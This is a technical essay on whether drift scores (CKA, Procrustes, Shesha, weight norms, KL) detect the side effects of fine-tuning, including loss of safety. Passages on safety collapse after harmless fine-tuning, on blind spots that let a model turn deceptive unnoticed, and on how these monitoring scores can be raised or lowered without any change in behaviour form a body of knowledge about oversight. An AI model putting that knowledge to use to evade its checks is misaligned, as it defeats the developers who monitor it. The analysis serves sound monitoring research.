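The left side is the average squared movement of the activations. On the right, the first term is the squared mean shift and the second is the part that varies from text to text. The two terms are 4 and 0 in the table's first row, and 0 and 4 in the second. Reporting both shows how far the activations moved and how much of that movement was shared across texts. Harmless changes also raise the total, so a developer needs a matched benign control to interpret it.

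Activation changes that differ from text to text rarely cancel exactly when averaged over a finite sample. If they point in random directions with a typical length of 2, the mean shift over 400 texts is still about 2/√400 = 0.1. A mean shift of that size is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning moved the activations in a shared direction.

### How realistic a uniform push is

Real fine-tuning often comes close to doing what the example describes. Researchers already change models' behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the activations, a technique called steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to its output whatever the input. Ordinary training can also change the biases of models that have them.

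Such a change can have large effects. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only steering vectors, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and found improvements similar to those from full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. The gains were in mathematical ability, not changes in character, but they show that adding a constant vector to the activations can produce much of the effect of fine-tuning.

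LoRA can learn something similar without being restricted to it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examined the vectors that trained LoRA adapters added at one layer. For each task, it compared the vectors for 20 tokens from a training example with those for 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of the 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter moved activations along a single line even on unrelated text. The added vector can still change length or reverse direction from token to token. CKA would detect that variation but miss the constant part of the shift.

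A uniform push is guaranteed to leave CKA unchanged only at the layer where the push occurs. Later layers apply nonlinear operations that affect activations unequally, so a uniform push at layer 10 may change CKA at layer 20. Some preprocessing, such as scaling each activation to length 1 before centring, also makes the push detectable, because the push usually changes the direction of short vectors more than that of long ones. Procrustes without centring also responds to the push. The mean shift measures the push more directly than either option and gives a direction that the developer can investigate. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses movement along trait directions as an alarm for misalignment, though that requires choosing the traits in advance.

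Klabunde and colleagues note that a few dimensions of language model activations often have much larger means and variances than the rest, which distorts cosine similarity. The usual remedy is to rescale each dimension to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the developer does this separately for each model, the rescaling removes any shift that is the same across all inputs, so the comparison can miss it again. Using the reference model's means and variances for both models avoids this problem.

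### Testing the scores themselves

Ding and colleagues introduced a way to evaluate similarity scores using two requirements from statistical testing. A score should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, staying low when a change makes no practical difference. A backstop has to meet the same requirements for changes in a model's character rather than its ability.

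They tested sensitivity on BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers in each activation. They split the activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and deleted the components one by one, starting with the one along which the activations varied least. After each deletion, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell positive from negative sentences from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once the score exceeded the typical value for two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

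At BERT's last layer, CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes passed the threshold after about 85% of the components were deleted, when accuracy was 70%. An older score, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), passed it after about 55% were deleted, when accuracy was still 75%.

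PWCCA did badly on specificity, however. For two BERT models trained from different starting weights, it gave a larger distance between their seventh layers than between one model's seventh layer and any other layer of that model. CKA did much better on this test, and Procrustes fell between the two.

CKA's low sensitivity follows from its formula. When two sets of activations have the same principal directions and differ only in their singular values (the sizes of their components), CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate. Suppose the reference activations have one component of size 10 and ten of size 2, and fine-tuning removes all ten small ones. This removes 29% of the variance, but 1 − CKA is only 0.008, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.31 out of a possible 2. This matters for character because the activations of an assistant that rarely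 flatters anyone will vary little along a flattery direction, which may well be among the small components.

The 97% figure still understates how well CKA would work as a drift score. Two BERT models with different starting weights usually differ far more than a model and its own fine-tuned copy, so a threshold based on that difference is very high. A developer would instead set the threshold using matched benign controls, and CKA might then detect the damage much earlier. How much earlier depends on how far harmless fine-tuning moves the activations, which this experiment doesn't measure.

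Another experiment by Ding and colleagues is closer to the problem of unlisted traits. They took 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores using only ordinary sentences, yet the scores' rank correlations with the differences in trick-sentence accuracy were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

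Activations on ordinary text therefore contained some information about behaviour on text outside the sample. This is encouraging for a backstop, because a KL guarantee does not cover prompts outside the set. But the result was weaker when the models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 on a test with antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on a test with numbers.

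### CKA can move while behaviour stays the same

CKA can also give false alarms. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2023) found that in many cases it is easy to change CKA without substantially changing what a model does. Klabunde and colleagues describe an extreme example in which Davari and colleagues started with two identical sets of activations and moved a single point in one set. CKA fell almost to zero, but the classes in the data remained just as easy to separate.

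A single outlying text can dominate CKA because a point that is far enough from the others accounts for nearly all the variance in its set. The table of dot products then mostly reflects which text is the outlier, regardless of where the other texts lie. In a drift check, a prompt with strange formatting could have this effect if its activation is unusually large in one of the models. Recomputing CKA with each text left out in turn would reveal such a prompt.

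Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, showed that training can also lower CKA while leaving accuracy essentially unchanged. They inserted an extra linear layer into the middle of an image classifier, set so that it initially changed nothing. They then trained that layer to lower the CKA between its input and its output while keeping the classifier's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7. Pairs of separately trained networks of the same general type scored higher, averaging 0.92 after a similar layer had aligned their activations.

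These scores can also make the opposite error, as the rotation in the earlier table suggests. CKA, Procrustes and pairwise distances all ignore rotations, but the later layers of a trained network are sensitive to them because they learned to use particular directions. Csiszárik and colleagues note that most rotations of the activations would ruin a network's performance while leaving CKA at 1. Two models can therefore have a perfect CKA and completely different outputs, so no activation score of this kind can provide a guarantee like the one for KL.

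*Contravariance Theory* (2026) supports these results with a proof that duplicating some of a network's features, which adds no information, can push linear CKA close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the number of dimensions fixed and is unlikely to have such an extreme effect, but it can change how strongly different features contribute.

Small samples also bias ordinary CKA upwards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the score tends towards 1 as the number of dimensions (D) grows relative to the number of samples (N), even for unrelated data. For two matrices of independent random numbers, the expected value is roughly D/(D + N), which is 0.99 with 50 texts and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still hide drift. A debiased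 version of CKA corrects for this, and a developer with only a few hundred prompts should use it.

### Shesha and the trade-off with false alarms

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compares CKA and Procrustes with Shesha, a score Raju had introduced earlier. The original version of Shesha measures one model at a time. It splits the activation dimensions into two random halves, uses each half to compute the pairwise distances between texts, and correlates the two lists of distances. The drift experiments use a different formula, the fourth score described above, which the appendix gives as 1 minus the Spearman correlation between the two models' cosine distances.

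Raju applied all three scores to 23 pairs of models with between 0.14 and 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair was a pretrained model and the assistant built from it. Each pair processed 200 short texts of four types: facts, descriptions, instructions and conversation. Average drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by debiased CKA. The gap between these two scores was largest for the Llama models, at 34.0% by Shesha and 6.5% by CKA, and small for the BLOOM models.

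Raju concludes that Shesha is about twice as sensitive as CKA. But the two percentages measure different things, loss of rank correlation and loss of alignment, so a larger number doesn't by itself mean better detection. CKA's emphasis on the largest components is a more plausible explanation for the gap than its invariance to rotation, which Raju gives as part of the reason. Invariance to rotation can't explain the gap here, because rotating the activations leaves Shesha's cosine distances unchanged too.

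These percentages are hard to interpret. One pair compares Pythia-1B with a version pretrained separately on the same data with duplicates removed, yet its Shesha drift was only 10.6%, lower than for all but one of the other pairs. A low score therefore doesn't mean that one model is a lightly edited copy of the other. The remaining pairs each compare a pretrained model with an assistant made from it, so they give little idea of how much drift to expect when a developer updates an existing assistant.

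The false alarm results come from a separate experiment. Raju added LoRA matrices of various ranks and initial sizes to language models, and counted a case as stable if accuracy on a sentiment task fell by less than 1%. The figure for this experiment, based on 124 observations, shows false alarms in 38.7% of stable cases for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha. The introduction and main text give 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. Raju doesn't explain the discrepancy, but in both sets of figures Procrustes has about six times as many false alarms as Shesha.

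Much of that difference may come from where the alarm threshold sits. Procrustes gives higher readings for small disturbances, so a threshold that suits Shesha will be too low for it. Raju's experiment with random noise in 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, makes this clear:

| Noise level | Loss of accuracy | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
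| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |
| 0.30 | 9.4% | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.484 |

With a threshold of 0.05, Procrustes would raise an alarm at the lowest of these noise levels, before accuracy had fallen at all. Raising its threshold to 0.15 would delay the alarm to about the noise level at which Shesha raises one with a threshold of 0.05. Which measure raises an alarm first therefore depends on the thresholds chosen, and this also applies to Raju's finding that Shesha crossed a 5% threshold before CKA in 19 of 26 models and tied in the other seven.

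AUROC avoids this problem. On the LoRA cases, the three scores had nearly the same AUROC: 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With thresholds set to allow 5% false positives, Shesha caught 90.2% of the degraded cases and Procrustes caught 85.4%. This advantage is modest, and it was reported by the person who proposed Shesha.

All these tests measured accuracy on a task, and the three scores predicted it about equally well. In the noise experiment, the rank correlations with loss of accuracy were 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. Raju did not test whether any model had become more deceptive or sycophantic. A model could keep its full accuracy at classifying film reviews while becoming much more likely to lie, and an alarm about that model would count as false in this experiment.

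## Weight distance: how far the parameters moved

Weight distance measures how far fine-tuning moved the model's parameters. Computing it requires both sets of weights but no prompts, so it can't miss a change because the prompts were badly chosen. Even a behaviour that appears only after one rare phrase requires some weights to change. If the distance is exactly zero, the two models are identical. Any other value is hard to interpret, because the effect on behaviour depends heavily on which weights moved and in which direction.

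### Three norms and an example

For a weight matrix W in the reference model and its counterpart W′ in the fine-tuned model, the difference is ΔW = W′ − W. Three norms can reduce it to one number:

- The Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F, which also appears in the formula for CKA, is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two matrices.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
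- The spectral norm, ‖ΔW‖₂, is the largest factor by which ΔW stretches any input vector. It equals the largest singular value of ΔW.

Suppose ΔW has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The L1 norm is 12, and the Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50, or 7.07. ΔWᵀΔW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values of ΔW are the square roots of these eigenvalues, 6.71 and 2.24, and the spectral norm is the larger of these, 6.71. A matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) has the same Frobenius norm but a spectral norm of only 5, because it stretches every input equally, whereas ΔW stretches inputs along (1, 1) the most.

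Larger matrices tend to have larger norms, so a developer should divide the norm of the change by the norm of the original matrix. If W has a Frobenius norm of 100, the change in the example is 7.1%. The developer should report this relative norm for each layer, because a large change in one small layer barely affects the total.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports the cosine between the weights of a pretrained model and those of the assistant built from it. It was at least 0.99 in all seven pairs. If both sets of weights have about the same length, the relative change is √(2 − 2 × cosine), or at most about 14%. For three specialist models in mathematics and coding, the cosine with the original model was 0.20 to 0.60, which implies a relative change of roughly 90% to 125%. The specialist models had trained on far more data, so these large distances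 reflect a lot of technical training and are not evidence about character.

With LoRA, the difference is

ΔW = (α/r) · BA

where α is a constant that the developer chooses and r is the rank. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, used r = 64 and α = 128, so their difference was 2BA. Leaving out the factor would halve the norm. The developer must also measure the product and not A and B separately, because doubling B and halving A changes both matrices but leaves the model the same. There is no need to build the full product: ‖BA‖²_F is the sum of the entries of BᵀB multiplied one by one with those of AAᵀ, and both of these matrices are only r × r.

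### Equal distances, different effects

Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, scaled so that the change to each matrix had the same Frobenius norm as the change from real post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60% to 5%. Weight changes of the same size can therefore produce either a useful assistant or a broken model. A smaller change isn't necessarily safer either, since fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned with a smaller norm than it needs to make the model narrowly misaligned.

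Combining two norms doesn't solve this problem. The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, measures how many directions a change is spread over. It is 1.1 for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and 2 for the matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of data and reported the stable rank as a fraction of its maximum.

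| Change to the weights | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | 0.093 |
| Fine-tuning on code | 0.094 |
| Preference training, real labels | 0.053 |
| Preference training, half the labels swapped at random | 0.055 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia with the words in random order | 0.042 |

The measure easily separates training from noise, but it doesn't show what the model learned. Preference training gave almost the same value whether the labels meant anything. The singular vectors of ΔW, which give the directions of the change, are more useful for investigating what happened.

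Some changes to the weights have no effect on the outputs. An attention layer without biases multiplies its input by a value matrix and later by an output matrix. Doubling the value matrix and halving the output matrix gives the same result, even though the matrices have changed by 100% and 50%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used rotations and reorderings of this kind to scramble layers of a Qwen model without altering what it computed. Ordinary training is unlikely to move the weights far in such directions, because the training loss is flat along them. But someone who converts or deliberately rewrites a model could raise the score this way without changing the model's behaviour.

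Training settings affect the score too. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the gradient's size. A higher learning rate or a longer run therefore tends to increase the distance whatever the data contains. With LoRA, raising r while keeping α fixed shrinks the factor α/r. A comparison with a matched benign control is fair only if both runs share all these settings.

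The developer also needs to confirm that it has the right reference model. Altaf found that the main release of the pretrained OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the fine-tuned model supposedly built from it. A separately published checkpoint had a cosine of 0.995 and was probably the real starting point. The mismatch did not show up in the stable rank, which was 0.077 with the main release and 0.080 with the separate checkpoint.

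### Changes that rounding hides

Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Neighbouring values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding discards any change smaller than about |w|/256. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

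This rounding explains much of why reinforcement learning appears to change only a small part of a network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared released bfloat16 models before and after such training, and reported that at least 68.5% of the parameters had not changed. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran the same training in float32, a much finer format, they got models with identical performance but without this large share of unchanged parameters.

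*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured weight changes at each training step in five models. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the update. How many values changed depended mainly on the learning rate.

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, which largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, but they argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation because the changes also cluster in particular places. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, about 58% changed in both, against roughly 43% expected by chance. Rounding may account for some of this overlap,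 because small updates are more likely to survive rounding when the weight is small, and every run starts with the same small weights.

A developer should also measure the copy of the model that users will get. Training software often updates a float32 master copy and rounds it to bfloat16 to generate answers, and the two copies can behave as different models. In the reinforcement-learning experiments in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the rounded copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master, and the saved master could score 12 to 50 percentage points lower on the task than its rounded copy.

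Both models should also be in the same format. Rounding a float32 model to bfloat16 produces a relative Frobenius norm of about 0.1% to 0.2%, even without training. Conversely, training that stores its only copy of the weights in bfloat16 can lose most of its changes, as in Altaf's first runs, where 77% to 98% of the weights never moved.

### From weight change to KL

For small changes, a standard formula shows how the direction and length of a weight change combine to change the outputs. Put all the weights into one long vector θ, and let δ be the change. For each possible answer y, let g(y) be the gradient of its log-probability, which lists how fast log P(y) rises as each weight increases. Then

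log P_new(y) ≈ log P_old(y) + g(y)·δ + ½ δᵀH(y)δ

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives. Forward KL is the average of log P_old(y) − log P_new(y) over answers from the reference model. The g(y)·δ term averages to zero, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. For the same reason, the average of H(y) is −F, where F is the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ. This leaves

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ½ · average of (g(y)·δ)²

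F is the Fisher information matrix. The formula means that KL is about half the average squared change in log-probability. The same approximation holds for reverse KL.

Suppose a model with only two weights, a and b, answers "Yes" or "No", and the log-odds of "Yes" are 20a + 0.2b. Both weights start at zero, so each answer has a probability of 50%. F has rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01), which reflects that the model is far more sensitive to a than to b.

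| Change in (a, b) | Length of the change | KL in nats | New probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 59.9% |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 51.0% |
| (−0.01, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The shortest change has by far the largest effect. The change to b is ten times as long as the change to a but produces a hundredth of the KL. The longest change has no effect because its two parts cancel.

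The largest and smallest eigenvalues of F, written λ and μ, turn this into limits:

½ μ‖δ‖² ≤ KL ≤ ½ λ‖δ‖²

In the example λ is about 100, so any change shorter than 0.02 keeps KL below about 0.02 nats. If the developer knew λ, a small enough weight distance could therefore guarantee a small change in behaviour. But a large distance doesn't guarantee a large one, because μ is zero. Zhu and colleagues use the lower limit to argue that a reinforcement-learning step with low KL can't move the weights far. They have to assume that the model is at least somewhat sensitive in every direction the step uses.

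For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. F also depends on the prompts, so weighting the distance by it means the measurement now requires text. A developer who has both models can measure KL directly much more easily. The formula mainly helps explain why a small weight change can do so much damage.

### Why fine-tuning reaches safety-relevant directions

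In February 2026, Springer and colleagues rejected an argument, also suggested by the formula, that training on harmless mathematics should almost never damage safety. The argument assumes that safety depends on a small number d of very sensitive directions among the n dimensions of the weights. A change in a random direction puts only about d/n of its squared length into those directions, which is one millionth for 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion weights.

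In practice, a small change to the weights can greatly weaken a model's safety. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on just 100 harmless instructions weakened a model's refusals. They also cite an experiment in which pruning a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while pruning a random 3% had almost no effect. If safety loss were proportional to how far the weights moved on average, pruning either set would have done about the same damage.

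Their explanation is that gradient descent follows a curved path. Suppose one weight, m, controls mathematical skill and another, s, controls safety. Both start at zero, and the training loss is −m − k·s·m, where k measures how strongly the two interact. At the start, the gradient has no component along s, so the first step doesn't affect safety. But once m has grown, increasing s also lowers the loss, and training begins to push s as well. After a short training time t,

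m ≈ t and s ≈ kt²/2

If the model's sensitivity to s is λ, the damage to safety is ½λs² = λk²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time doubles m, quadruples s and multiplies the damage by 16, even though a check of the first gradient would have shown no problem.

Springer and colleagues generalise this into the alignment instability condition, which has three parts. Safety must depend on a few highly sensitive directions, the first fine-tuning gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the training loss must bend the training path towards them. They argue that under this condition, damage to safety is inevitable and grows with the fourth power of training time.

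This mechanism is plausible, but Springer and colleagues don't show that it causes the damage seen in practice. Requiring the path to bend towards the sensitive directions assumes much of what the argument is meant to explain, and they didn't measure this bending in any real model because doing so takes too much compute. Their proof also leaves an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short training times, so the proof as written doesn't establish the fourth-power law.

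Experiments by Springer and colleagues show that the amount of training poorly predicts how harmful a model's answers become. They fine-tuned two small assistants on seven datasets, and a judge model rated the assistants' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
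| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random ordinary instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

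Every dataset except the dialogue summaries had 100 examples, and the settings were the same within each column. Even so, harmfulness in the fully fine-tuned Llama model ranged from 1.38 after mathematics to 4.51 after openly harmful answers. The same mathematics problems increased harmfulness much more in Qwen, but Qwen's learning rate was also twice as high. Two of the LoRA results for Llama are no higher than the original model's score, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

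Springer and colleagues also tested an overlap score, a rough version of δᵀFδ. They compressed each matrix's change to 4,096 numbers by random projection and estimated F from 100 safe answers. After full fine-tuning, the harmful and bad-advice datasets had clearly higher overlap than the harmless ones. The instructions selected to weaken safety raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but their overlap wasn't clearly different from that of harmless data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. A larger update also raises the score, and they don't compare it with the plain Frobenius norm, so it isn't clear how much of the score's success comes from the update's direction and how much from its size.

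### Restraining rotation

If a few directions matter most, a developer can try to protect them during training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), published in May, does this with the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into input directions, matching output directions and a stretch factor for each pair. Fine-tuning can rotate these directions, so that the matrix's strongest effects apply to different inputs or produce different outputs. The method adds a penalty to the training loss for each matrix:

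penalty ∝ ‖UₖᵀΔWVₖ‖²_F

Uₖ and Vₖ contain the k output and input directions with the largest stretch factors in the original matrix. The penalty therefore applies only to the part of ΔW that links the strongest input directions to the strongest output directions. If k covers every direction, the penalty becomes the ordinary squared Frobenius norm. The strongest directions take less computation to find than the sensitive directions of F, but they are an imperfect substitute. In the first attention layer, the top 5% block captured only about 20% of the squared gradients used to estimate F.

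In tests on three Llama and Qwen assistants trained on mathematics, the penalty reduced rotation in most layers and kept average activations closer to the original model's than ordinary fine-tuning did. Because the penalty acted directly on the weights, this is better evidence that weight movement causes activation drift than a correlation would be.

The effect on safety was much less consistent. The three models' average scores on safety tests were 60.6, 70.5 and 60.8 with the penalty, compared with 57.8, 70.3 and 60.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison also included dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It often moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations further than the other methods did, but the model's safety score was 66.0 afterwards, compared with 65.9 before training.

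## Does drift predict lost abilities?

Most experiments that compare drift scores with behaviour measure forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Forgetting is convenient to study because benchmarks with known right answers already exist, and researchers can run them on hundreds of models without a human or judge model rating each answer. Developers also have reason to care about it, since a model that learns tax law but forgets how to code is a worse product.

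A model can get worse at mathematics and stay just as honest, so losing an ability is different from a change in character. Such losses are still the best evidence on whether a general drift score tracks the side effects of fine-tuning.

### The toy network behind the strongest result

In September 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed an "empirical forgetting law", under which forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. They had found that reinforcement learning made models forget less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. They attributed the difference to reinforcement learning keeping this KL divergence small.

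Testing the idea required far more runs than were practical with language models, so they used a three-layer network. They trained it on two tasks: classifying pictures of clothing, and judging whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. In the second task, the network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so many different sets of answers score 100%. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. With 15 learning rates and checkpoints saved during training, they had about 500 runs for each training method.

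The researchers fitted a quadratic curve for each drift score to predict forgetting from that score. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Drift score | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
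| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |

Runs from every training method fell on one curve for forward KL, whereas each method had its own curve for activation change. The Fisher-weighted distance did no better than the spectral norm, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed its weights from old-task inputs, which KL didn't use. The activation scores are plain distances, so the table has no results for CKA or Procrustes.

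A high learning rate could raise both KL and forgetting without one causing the other. Shenfeld and colleagues answer this objection well, at least for the toy network. They worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

KL may still predict lost abilities better in the toy task than it would elsewhere. The network has only ten outputs, which both tasks share. Training that pushes every even digit towards the label 0 could easily push some clothing towards 0 as well, so drift on the new task may be almost the same as drift on the old one. A language model has many more ways to change its answers on one task without changing its answers on another.

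### Looser fits in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained dozens of versions of the 3-billion-parameter assistant Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks that cover common sense, general knowledge, instruction following, coding and truthfulness. Here the curve predicting forgetting from KL had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares curve always average zero, so that average doesn't rule out other causes.

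They measured KL on the new task here too, so the 0.71 isn't direct evidence of how well a broad prompt set would work. Their closest test of that compared activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that considers only each text's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. Activations on unrelated text therefore distinguished the method that caused more forgetting, but the comparison doesn't show whether the score can rank individual runs that used the same method.

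Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen assistants with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, which included two safety datasets. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and this drop was 0.52. A straight line through their results therefore explains about 27% of the variation (0.52 squared), compared with 71% for Shenfeld and colleagues' curve.

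The results for the two smallest models show where KL mispredicts lost abilities. Each cell gives the KL, then the percentage points lost on other tasks.

| Model and new task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
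| Llama 1B, puzzle | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, puzzle | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, which supports Shenfeld and colleagues. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL predicted forgetting even less well across rows. Llama lost nothing after reinforcement learning on the puzzle, with a KL of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points after training on its own answers to knowledge questions, with a KL of 3.0. Any threshold low enough to flag that Qwen model would also have flagged the undamaged Llama model.

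Other studies of language models have found even weaker evidence that drift predicts lost abilities. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) correlated KL per token on the training data with losses in instruction following and mathematics. The eight correlations ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, and most were positive after training on invented news but negative after training on biomedical documents. Each correlation used only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The results therefore don't confirm the law, but they don't give much evidence against it.

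### An image model where CKA did well

In the toy network, activation change was a mediocre predictor. The result was much better in a November 2026 experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP can sort images into categories it never trained on, and fine-tuning tends to damage this ability. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) ran 48 fine-tunes on satellite images or pet photographs, using full fine-tuning or LoRA, four learning rates and three random seeds. Xia then measured how much of the original accuracy each model kept on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 categories.

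CKA between the original and fine-tuned models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy the runs retained. Xia added 48 runs with textures and traffic signs after fixing the analysis, and the correlation on those was 0.95. Measuring CKA required only a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task, and CKA after the first of six training epochs predicted final retention as well as CKA at the end.

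CKA wasn't clearly better than simpler scores. The average change in the direction of CLIP's output vectors had correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 (ignoring the sign), and relative weight change had 0.84 and 0.88. In Xia's statistical test on the original 48 runs, neither score's correlation differed significantly from CKA's. Weight change was misleading in one case. Training only the last block at a high learning rate moved the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, but the model kept 84% of its accuracy, compared with 22% after full fine-tuning.

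A correlation of 0.96 also overstates how useful CKA would be for choosing a model. Among the satellite-image runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the run with the highest CKA retained 50%, compared with an average of 41% for a run chosen at random.

### Why the results differ

The range of training settings probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the losses caused by drift vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and unrelated noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Drift then explains 100/(100 + 4), or 96%, of the variance in total losses. If a developer tries only sensible settings, and the standard deviation of the losses from drift falls to 1 point, drift explains only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, with the same noise.

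The learning rates in the toy experiment differed by a factor of more than 300, and those in Xia's by a factor of 33. For full fine-tuning on satellite images, retained accuracy fell from 55% at the lowest rate to under 4% at the highest, and almost any measure of change would detect a difference that large. Within each of the four combinations of dataset and training method, CKA's correlation with retention fell to an average of 0.79. The models in one combination had barely forgotten anything, so there was little variation to predict.

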